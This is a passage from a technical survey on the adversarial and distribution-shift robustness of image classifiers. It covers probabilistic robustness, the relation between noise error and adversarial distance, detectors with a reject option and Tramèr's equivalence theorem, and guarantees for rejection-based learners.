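"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial image changes poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Only larger and more varied training sets helped on several natural shifts, and the best of those models narrowed the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

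Models trained on web data have since departed from this pattern. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. In the 2020 comparison, models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet performed close to chance on ImageNet-A. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, is also less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet (66.7 percent against 76), but it reaches 47.8 percent on ImageNet-A and 60.9 percent on ImageNetV2, according to *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025). *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites work by Fang and colleagues that traces CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data.

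### Most perturbations instead of all

Two classifiers can have the same average-case error but very different worst-case (robust) error. Suppose classifier A mislabels 2 percent of the permitted versions of every image, while classifier B mislabels all permitted versions of 2 percent of the images and no versions of the rest. Both have 2 percent error on random perturbations, but A has 100 percent robust error and B has 2 percent.

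Wang and colleagues (2019), who use the corrupted-instance definition, recommend averaging over random perturbations when the changes come from imperfect sensors. A medical network that resists every attack on 80 percent of scans might still fail often under ordinary noise on the other 20 percent. Average accuracy under random noise also drops less between training and test images than accuracy under attack. Under random noise, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 96.3 percent training accuracy and 88.1 percent test accuracy, a gap of 8.2 points. Against PGD with the same perturbation budget, it had 67.3 and 40.1 percent, a gap of 27.2 points.

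An average still hides whether a few images fail often or all images fail occasionally. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an image as an error only if more than a chosen share ρ of its random perturbations fool the classifier:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]>\rho\Big]$$

Classifier A has 100 percent error when ρ is 1 percent and no error when ρ is 5 percent. Classifier B has 2 percent error in both cases. At ρ = 0, the definition is the same as robust error, except that it ignores sets of perturbations that a random draw has zero probability of hitting.

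Their training method draws random perturbations of each image and lowers the average loss over the fraction ρ of them with the highest loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy in percent, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Unmodified images | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
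| Probabilistic | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The probabilistic method has the best result in the middle column and loses almost no standard accuracy, but an attacker defeats it on nearly every image. It suits a system that has to cope with sensor noise, but it offers no security because an attacker looks for the few bad perturbations it tolerates.

Part of the theoretical case for relaxing the requirement concerns sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to get close to the best achievable error. Robey and colleagues prove that for any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a class of classifiers that takes on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples to learn with ρ = 0, but only a constant number with any ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀, as in ordinary learning. If ρ₀ is one in a million, the logarithm is about 20. The class depends on ρ₀, and the theorem doesn't show that tolerating a few bad perturbations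 reduces the data needed for every class, or for neural networks in particular.

A second theorem concerns two classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. For any fixed ρ above zero, the best linear classifier's probabilistic error exceeds the lowest possible standard error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d, but for ρ = 0 the excess does not vanish. In many dimensions, a random change has almost no component in the direction that separates the classes. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a random change drawn from a ball of radius 0.5 typically moves an image by only about 0.009 along any given direction, whereas an attacker can move it the full 0.5.

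### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The same geometry makes it possible to predict, from a classifier's error rate in random noise, how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Ford and colleagues start with a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. Let a correctly classified image lie at distance d from the boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. Along any single direction, noise of this kind is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many input values there are. The classifier is wrong when that part exceeds d, so its error rate μ in noise is

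$$\mu=\Pr[\sigma Z>d]=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(t) is the probability that Z falls below t. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23.

The noise is far longer than the distance to the nearest error, because its typical length is σ√n for n input values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 39. Random noise of this length causes an error only once in a hundred tries, while an attacker who picks the right direction can cause one with a change about 170 times shorter. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

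The formula also indicates how hard it is to eliminate small adversarial examples. Moving the nearest error to a distance of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, would require an error rate of about 3 in 10 million under this noise.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the linear prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1 percent error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most from the prediction, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as the error rates in noise suggest, and that they can be explained without an unusually shaped boundary.

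The prediction can still be badly wrong for a single image. Under noise with σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labeled a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1 percent of the time, which gives a predicted distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error. An attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which allowed any wrong label, found an image labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

A version of the result holds for boundaries of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which is related to the theorem about bit strings, implies that when μ is below one half, at least half of an image's noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. These errors are near the noisy images but not necessarily near the original.

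The link between resisting attacks and resisting noise also has an exception. On MNIST images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, an adversarially trained network had 78.2 percent accuracy, while an ordinary network had 96.9 percent. Ford and colleagues explain this result by saying that the adversarially trained network seems to have learned to turn pixels black or white at a threshold, a highly nonlinear operation.

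### Adversarially trained models on corrupted images

Ford and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the corruption benchmark, to test the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released. They compared it with an ordinary network and with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.1. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities except in the last row.

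| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

Adversarial training raised the overall score by 4.6 points, but training on noise raised it slightly more and needs no attack at each step. The overall score also does not show the large losses in fog and low contrast. A plausible reason for these losses is that both conditions shrink the differences between pixels, and adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small differences.

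A training method can help with random changes to an image even if it fails against attackers. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken. On a small-image version of ImageNet-P, a network trained with it still changed its answer between frames 41 percent less often.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained the same network design with and without adversarial training on five sets of 32 × 32 medical images. They used an attack budget of 4/255 and tuned each model separately. On tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.6 to 76.1 percent and raised it on corrupted ones from 24.9 to 45.8. On retinal scans, clean accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.6 percent while corrupted accuracy rose from 27.7 to 60.9. These figures give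 every class equal weight. The adversarially trained network did best under corruption on every set except the chest X-rays for pneumonia.

Mouton and colleagues attribute this result to nonrobust features, faint patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. To isolate these features, they perturbed each training image until a network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. Only the faint patterns now matched the labels. A new network trained on tissue slides altered this way still reached 59.2 percent accuracy on clean test images, compared with 11 percent for guessing. On corrupted images, networks trained this way did only slightly better than chance on every dataset except the chest X-rays. This supports the explanation, but the ordinary networks were not trained against corruptions, and such training might have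 narrowed their disadvantage. Mouton and colleagues also tested only artificial corruptions, not images from independent sources such as other hospitals.

### Adversarially trained models on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues compared models under several kinds of natural shift, although the models date from 2020 or earlier. Relative to what their standard accuracy predicted, adversarially trained models did best on video. The video test takes a model's worst prediction among 20 frames around a chosen one, and neighbouring frames look nearly identical to a person. Average effective robustness was 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But for ResNet-50 models, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Ordinary training still gave these models higher accuracy on the shifted frames, because adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by more than it improved stability.

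The gains were clearer on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model with an added denoising step had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than its ordinary counterpart.

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on spurious features, which accompany the correct label in most training images but do not determine it. In a standard example, most photographs of water birds have water in the background, and a classifier that relies on the water fails on a water bird photographed on land. Earlier work found that adversarial training increases this reliance with an ℓ2 budget, and also with an ℓ∞ budget when the spurious feature has a larger scale.

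In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which the effect reverses. They trained a linear classifier on synthetic Gaussian data, perturbed the data against it, trained a second classifier on the result and tested the second classifier on data without the spurious correlation. When the correlation in the training data was moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature in a broad range of cases. When the correlation was extreme, the perturbations helped only if the genuine feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. Standard adversarial training on the same kind of data gave similar results.

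Separability matters because an ℓ∞ attack can shift every feature by the same amount, which removes a larger share of the signal from a less separable feature. If the class averages are at −1 and +1 for the genuine feature and at −2 and +2 for the spurious one, a shift of 0.5 towards the other class removes half of the genuine signal but only a quarter of the spurious one. With equal noise in both features, training on the shifted data then favors the spurious feature (the water) over the genuine one (the bird).

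## Robustness as detecting or rejecting attacked inputs

A system can decline to label a suspicious input. For example, a content filter can pass an image to a human moderator, and a face-recognition lock can ask for a password. Under a third meaning of "robust", a classifier may therefore reject inputs, as long as it still labels clean ones correctly.

### Robust error with detection

A classifier with a reject option, which many papers call a detector, returns either a label or the symbol ⊥ for "rejected". Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines its error against an attacker who can move an input by a distance d of up to ε:

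$$\text{robust error with detection}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d(x,z)\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(z)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

The detector succeeds on an example only if it assigns the clean input x its correct label y and, for every input z within distance ε of x, either outputs y or rejects. Suppose a detector rejects 8 of 100 clean test images and mislabels 4, and an attacker can obtain a wrong label for 20 of the other 88. The robust error with detection is then (8 + 4 + 20)/100, or 32 percent.

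Rejecting a clean input has to count as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Rejecting an attacked input does not count as an error in this formula. This is lenient because a detector may then discard many slightly perturbed inputs that it could have labelled correctly, as Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*.

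For a classifier that never rejects, the formula reduces to robust error, so at a given ε the option to reject can only help. Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, this option at most doubles the ε at which a classifier can achieve a given error. Many researchers had assumed that it helps a great deal, because noticing that something is wrong with an image seems easier than working out what the image originally showed.

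### Two points on a line

A small example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose there are only two clean inputs, equally likely, one at 0 with label A and one at 1.5 with label B. The attacker can move an input by up to 1. A detector that accepts only these two inputs makes no errors, because it labels both correctly and the attacker cannot move either one onto the other.

A classifier that cannot reject must label the input 0.7, which the attacker can reach from both clean points, 0 (labeled A) and 1.5 (labeled B). The label A is wrong if the input started at 1.5, and B is wrong if it started at 0, so every such classifier has a robust error of at least 50 percent. If the attacker can move an input by at most 1/2, the reachable intervals, −0.5 to 0.5 and 1 to 2, do not overlap, and a classifier that assigns A below 0.75 and B above it makes no errors.

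### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's theorem extends this to any data and any distance. If a detector has standard error α and robust error with detection β at distance ε, one can build a classifier with standard error at most α and robust error at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input z, which may be clean or attacked, the classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, output that label.
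2. If it rejects z, search for any input z′ within ε/2 of z that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for z′.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an example (x, y) on which the detector succeeds, and let the attacker move x to some z at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts z, its label is y, because z is well within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search cannot fail, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other input z′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

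$$d(x,z')\;\le\; d(x,z)+d(z,z')\;\le\;\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

and the detector gives no input within ε of x a wrong label. The classifier therefore outputs y in every case, and it can fail only on examples where the detector also fails, which are a share β of the total. Its standard error is at most α because it copies the detector's label for every clean input that the detector accepts.

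The proof uses the rule about clean rejections when it relies on the detector to accept x. Without that rule, a detector that rejects everything would satisfy the theorem's condition and the search would find nothing.

In the two-point example, the new classifier labels the input 0.4 by finding the accepted input 0. At 0.75 it finds no accepted input and guesses, which does no harm because an attacker limited to 1/2 can't reach that point. The example also shows that nobody can improve the factor of two. With clean points at 0 and 1.01, the same kind of detector is still perfect at ε = 1, but no classifier is perfect at ε much above 1/2.

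### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that has robust error β at distance ε/2. The detector rejects an input z if the classifier gives any input within ε/2 of z a different label from z. Otherwise, it outputs the classifier's label for z.

Suppose the classifier is robust on an example x with label y, meaning that it labels every input within ε/2 of x as y. The detector then accepts x and labels it y. If the attacker moves x to some z up to ε away, the midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint y. If the classifier gives z any other label, the detector rejects z because the midpoint is nearby and has a different label. The robust error with detection at distance ε is therefore at most β. For the classifier that switches from A to B at 0.75, the detector rejects everything between 0.25 and 1.25.

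Building a detector from a classifier in this way lowers standard accuracy, because the detector rejects any clean input that lies too close to a point the classifier labels differently. For example, a classifier with 90 percent standard accuracy and 79 percent robust accuracy at ε/2 gives a detector with 79 percent standard accuracy.

Tramèr states the result for any distance, but the proof requires a midpoint between two inputs. That midpoint may not exist for strings of bits, where distance is the number of flipped bits. Suppose 00 and 01 are both clean inputs with different labels. A perfect classifier has no robust error at distance 1/2, because an attacker must flip at least one whole bit. No detector can be robust at distance 1, because the attacker can turn 00 into 01, which the detector must accept and give the label for 01. The proof still works for images with whole-number colour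 values and an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps, because if a value changes by at most 8, some whole number is within 4 steps of both the old and new values.

### What the constructions preserve

The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. If a sender writes each bit three times, as 000 or 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid word into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid word. In Tramèr's first construction, clean inputs correspond to valid words, attacked inputs to damaged messages, and the search for an accepted input to choosing the nearest valid word.

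Both constructions change only how a trained model answers, so they need no additional training examples. Any proof that robust classification at distance ε requires a certain amount of data therefore also applies to robust detection at distance 2ε. The same goes for proofs that robust classifiers must lose standard accuracy on some tasks. (Tramèr's paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2 here, which appears to be a slip. In the two-point example no classifier is robust at distance 1, yet a detector is robust at distance 1/2.)

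The constructions do not preserve computing time because, as with measuring robust error exactly, there are far too many permitted images to check them all. A gradient method might find an accepted input quickly, but it is not guaranteed to. For the same reason, a proof that robust classification takes too much computing time on some task does not show that detection on that task does too.

### Fourteen published detectors

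The theorem can be used to judge claims about detectors. Suppose one paper presents a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, and another presents a detector with 90 percent robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. The first claim would have drawn immediate suspicion in 2022, when the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 percent. The second claim implies the first if we ignore computing time, but there was no comparable record to check it against.

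Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only separate error rates, so he added the standard error, the share of clean inputs rejected and the share of attacks missed to get the largest possible combined error. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 5, 20 and 19 percent, which add up to 44 percent and imply at least 56 percent robust accuracy with detection. The table shows this result and some of the others.

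| Data and the detector's budget | Robust accuracy with detection implied by the paper | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

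For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known, by 2 to 7 points for three of them and by more than ten points for the other nine. Some of these implied classifiers would still set records. For example, the detector with a budget of 26/255 implies a classifier with 80 percent robust accuracy at 13/255, while the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has 75.28 percent at the easier budget of 8/255. One MNIST claim could not be true, because it covered ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore replace the digit with one from another class.

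The detectors' claims could still be true, because the implied classifiers are extremely slow, and slow classifiers may be much more robust than fast ones, as they are on some artificial tasks. Tramèr doubts that this holds for photographs, because adversarial training already reaches 100 percent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. More computing power could hardly improve that result, which suggests that a lack of data is the main limit. The implied classifiers also use their extra time to classify images after training has finished. These arguments don't prove the claims false, but Tramèr's doubts gained support when many detectors failed against attacks that took them into account. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

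Results for certified methods, whose robust accuracy is mathematically proven, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39 percent robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37 percent at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33 and 32 percent. Tramèr considers this weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computing time clearly helps with certification, if only by making it possible to check every permitted input.

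### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another group of detectors looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of an animal outside the classifier's classes. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 such detectors, all of which work with an already trained classifier, also catch attacks. The paper scored each one by the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50 percent.

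Against PGD with a budget of 4/255 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, nine of the 16 detectors scored below 1 percent. They gave the attacked images higher familiarity scores than the clean ones nearly every time, probably because PGD keeps changing the image until the network is extremely confident in the wrong class. Reversing the score would catch this attack, but an attacker could respond by stopping at an ordinary level of confidence. Two detectors did well, scoring 99.95 and 95.23 percent. Both use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images and allows for how the features vary together. But the better of the two dropped to 52.9 percent against the one-step attack and to 49.2 percent against an attack that makes the smallest change it can.

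These attacks targeted only the classifier. *TriScore* (2026) also tests attacks that target both the classifier and the detector, whose threshold rejects 5 percent of clean images. These attacks maximize a weighted sum of two goals, fooling the classifier and making the image score as familiar on the detector. On the Swin-T network, attacks on the classifier alone left 16.3 percent of images both misclassified and undetected, compared with 99.3 percent for attacks on both with the most effective weighting. On the other three networks, that weighted attack left between 86 and 97 percent. More than 99 percent of the same images also escaped several standard detectors that the attack had not targeted. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a similar drop for a detector based on feature distances, from catching every attacked image to catching none.

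Detectors may work better when added to a classifier that is already robust. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) added one to an adversarially trained classifier, and robust accuracy rose from 55.9 to 83.1 percent against an attack that took the detector into account. The detector caught 73 percent of all attacks, but a smaller share of those that fooled the classifier. If it had caught 73 percent of those too, robust accuracy would have been 88.1 percent. The 83.1 percent is comparable with Tramèr's measure only if clean images that the detector rejects count as errors.

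### Certified detection and its rejection rates

A proof can rule out undetected attacks, but it may require the detector to reject a large share of clean inputs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, base their proof on the margin q(x), the amount by which the score of the predicted class exceeds the next highest score. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the network, a limit on how much its scores can change per unit of change in the input. If an ℓ2 change δ turns x into z and alters the predicted class, then

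$$q(z)\;\le\;\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2-q(x)\;\le\;\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$$

The attacker must use part of the budget to erase the old class's lead, leaving little to build a lead for the new class. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most √2·Lε therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, but it also rejects every clean input with a margin that small.

On a CIFAR-10 network with a known L, this detector rejected 10.5 percent of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, 58.5 percent at the usual budget of 0.5 and 95 percent at a budget of 1. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a certified detector doesn't count clean rejections. They acknowledge that a detector that rejects everything therefore qualifies, so they also report the rejection rates. Tramèr's measure counts rejected clean inputs as errors, so the robust accuracy with detection at 0.5 is at most 41.5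 percent. Zhang and colleagues' definition is stricter in another respect, because it requires the detector to catch attacks even on clean inputs that it would have rejected.

For ordinary networks, the known values of L are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value around each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting detectors caught every attack in the main tests, and the proof covered 62 to 83 percent of the attacks. But at a budget of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6 percent of clean images. Adversarially training the underlying network moves clean images away from the boundary, which reduced that rate to 32.2 percent while the detector still caught at least 99 percent of attacks.

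### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Rejection has a clearer theoretical advantage when the attacker is not limited to small changes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows arbitrary test inputs. Without a reject option, no guarantee would be possible in this setting, because the test inputs may have nothing in common with the training data.

Their learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from an arbitrary distribution Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and rejects everything outside S. The theory makes two main assumptions. The same rule must determine the correct labels in training and in testing, and this rule must belong to a known class of two-label classifiers with finite VC dimension d. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in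 every possible way.)

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h on the labelled examples. It then repeatedly looks for a classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on unrejected inputs that make up more than a fraction e of the test set. Each time it finds one, it rejects all test inputs on which c and h disagree, and it stops when no such c exists. Each round rejects more than a fraction e of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/e rounds.

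The argument for low error is short. The true rule agrees with h on every training example, because h makes no training errors. If h were wrong on more than a share e of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would itself be a suitable c, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejections of ordinary inputs are rare because the algorithm never rejects a training example, and new inputs from P resemble the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner satisfies

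$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S,\ h(x)\neq f(x)]\le 2e,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]\le e,\qquad e=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

where f is the true rule. For d = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 1 percent, e is about 3.4 percent. The learner then gives wrong labels to at most 6.8 percent of inputs from Q and rejects at most 3.4 percent of inputs from P. With 10,000 examples, e is about 29 percent and the guarantee is worth little. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes force an error on the order of √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning from P alone achieves roughly d/n.

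The guarantee limits the rejection rate on the training distribution P because no absolute limit is possible on the test distribution Q. If every test input is unlike the training data, rejecting them all may be the only safe course. But the rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the smallest share of inputs one would have to change to turn P into Q.

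The unlabelled test inputs are essential because without them an attacker who finds a single mistake can submit it repeatedly. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. They mixed these copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a method that decides what to reject without seeing the test inputs, had 0.02 percent error on ordinary letters but a reported 76.8 percent on the adversarial test set. A simplified version of their own method, which trains a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, had low error and rejected few ordinary letters.

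The result does not conflict with Tramèr's theorem, because the attacker and the learner act in a different order. In Tramèr's setting the attacker looks for a weakness in a fixed detector, whereas Rejectron chooses what to reject after the attacker has committed to a batch of test inputs. A variant of the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows h and the algorithm in advance. Working in batches suits a daily review of uploaded images better than a car's camera feed, where each frame needs an immediate response.

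When no classifier in the class is perfect, the guarantees weaken quickly. If the best one has error η on both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee both an error on Q and a rejection rate on P below √(η/8), which is 3.5 percent for η = 1 percent. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the trade-off. A rejection rate on the order of r gives an error on the order of λ/r, where λ measures how badly the best single classifier fits the training and test labels together. Ignoring constants, if λ is 1 percent, a rejection rate of 10 percent gives an error of 10 percent, and a rejection rate of 2 percent gives an error of 50 percent. The same paper shows how to build a learner with this trade-off from any efficient algorithm that can only accept or refuse a test set as a whole.

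Other work extends the approach to decisions made one at a time. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a stream into which an adversary inserts inputs, and counts an abstention as an error only if the adversary did not insert that input. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the idea to systems that imitate an expert's actions and may stop when conditions no longer match their training.

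### Predictions with a reliability radius

A learner can also attach a guarantee to each prediction without a batch of test inputs. The 2023 paper *Reliable learning in challenging environments* calls such a learner robustly reliable. For each test input, it either abstains or returns a label and a radius r. The label is correct for the original input if the attacker moved that input by less than r and the true rule belongs to the assumed class.

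The best possible learner considers every classifier in the class that fits all the training data. Suppose the class consists of thresholds on a line, the largest training input labelled 0 is at 2, and the smallest labelled 1 is at 3. Every threshold that fits the data then lies between 2 and 3. All of these thresholds label a test input at 5 as 1, and they agree on every point down to 3, so the learner outputs 1 with a radius of 2. They disagree at 2.5, so the learner abstains there. No learner could safely guarantee more, because any of these thresholds might be the true one.

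The radius depends on the definition of an error. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the radius extends only until an attacker could have started from an input whose label is different or uncertain. Under the error-region definition, the radius at 5 is infinite, because every remaining threshold gives 5 the same label, whatever the original input was.

For linear classifiers, the 2023 paper also shows that the learner rarely needs to abstain if the data follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian, with mean zero, unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Suppose an attacker can move an input by η₁ and the learner must still give a radius of η₂ afterwards. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the learner can do this for at least a share 1 − 2(η₁ + η₂) of inputs, minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With both distances at 0.05, the guaranteed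 share approaches 80 percent. The remaining inputs lie in a thin band around the boundary.

Solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimization problem, gives the radius for linear classifiers. How to compute it efficiently for neural networks is an open question. Large networks may pose a second obstacle because they can fit the same training data in many ways. If those fits disagree near most test images, a learner that predicts only when they all agree would abstain on nearly everything.

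## Why correct prediction under attack is the stronger requirement

Correct prediction under attack implies both other kinds of robustness (stability under distribution shift and the ability to reject attacked inputs), as long as all three refer to the same perturbation set. The argument assumes that the perturbation set U(x) contains every input within distance ε of x, including x itself, and that the classifier f has robust error β. This means that f labels every member of U(x) as y for a share 1 − β of examples (x, y).

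1. The standard error of f is at most β, because x is a member of U(x).
2. The robust error with detection of f at distance ε is at most β. A classifier that never rejects is a special kind of detector, and for such a detector the two error measures are identical.
3. If a distribution shift moves each input by at most ε and keeps its label, the error of f after the shift is at most β, because every moved input is still in the perturbation set it came from.

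Low standard error does not imply low robust error. Suppose half of all inputs are at 0 with label A and half are at 1 with label B, and an attacker can move an input by up to 0.4. A classifier that predicts A below 0.3 and B otherwise labels every clean input correctly, but the attacker can move an input from 0 to 0.4 and change the prediction to B. This classifier has a standard error of 0 and a robust error of 50 percent, while one with its boundary at 0.5 would have zero error on both measures.

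Successful detection doesn't imply robust classification at the same distance either. The detector that accepts only the clean inputs 0 and 1.5 is perfect at ε = 1, but every classifier that can't reject inputs has at least 50 percent robust error at that distance.

For distribution shift, the converse fails if we test only some of the shifts. The classifier with its boundary at 0.3 makes no errors when every input moves left by 0.4 or right by 0.2. When each input moves by a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4, it mislabels one eighth of the inputs that started at 0, or 6.25 percent of all inputs. When every input moves right by 0.4, its error reaches the full 50 percent. But low error under every permitted shift does imply low robust error, because the robust error equals the error under the worst shift.

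### Robust error as the error under the worst shift

The infinity-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest δ for which one could rearrange the first into the second without moving any probability farther than δ. Let W_ε(D) be the set of distributions we can reach from D by rearranging the inputs of each class within ε and leaving all labels unchanged. Then

$$\text{robust error}(f)=\max_{Q\in W_\epsilon(D)}\ \Pr_{(z,y)\sim Q}\big[f(z)\neq y\big]$$

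To prove this, we take any Q in the set and pair each moved input z with the x it came from. If f mislabels z, U(x) contains an input that f mislabels, so robust error already counts this example. The error on Q is therefore at most the robust error. An adversary reaches this limit by replacing each input with a permitted version that f mislabels, wherever one exists.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) works out when this argument is rigorous. For some very irregular classifiers, the set of inputs from which an attacker can reach an error has no well-defined probability in the standard (Borel) framework, so robust error is undefined. Using a somewhat larger collection of measurable sets fixes this. The issue matters little in practice, but Pydi and Jog note that ignoring it had led to incorrect proofs.

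The equality makes it possible to bound the error under untested shifts. Suppose an ageing sensor darkens every colour value by 5/255. A network with 30 percent robust error at 8/255 then has at most 30 percent error on the darkened images, if their labels still apply. The bound requires the true robust error, which an attack only estimates, so a guarantee needs a certified method.

Robust error lets the attacker see the classifier before choosing a shift, but this does not increase the error of the best possible classifier. Pydi and Jog prove that, for two classes in ordinary Euclidean space, some permitted shift is so hard that even a classifier designed for it does no better than the best robust classifier. For example, if the two classes have clean inputs at 0 and 1.5 and ε = 1, the shift moves both inputs to 0.75, where no classifier can tell them apart.

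When the two classes are equally common, the lowest achievable robust error is (1 − D_ε)/2. Here D_ε is the share of pairs more than 2ε apart when the inputs of one class are paired with those of the other so that as few pairs as possible are that far apart. If 10 percent of the pairs are within 2ε, the lowest robust error is 5 percent, because the attacker can move both inputs in such a pair to their midpoint, where any answer is wrong for one of them. Earlier researchers found this formula, and Pydi and Jog extended it to classes of unequal size.

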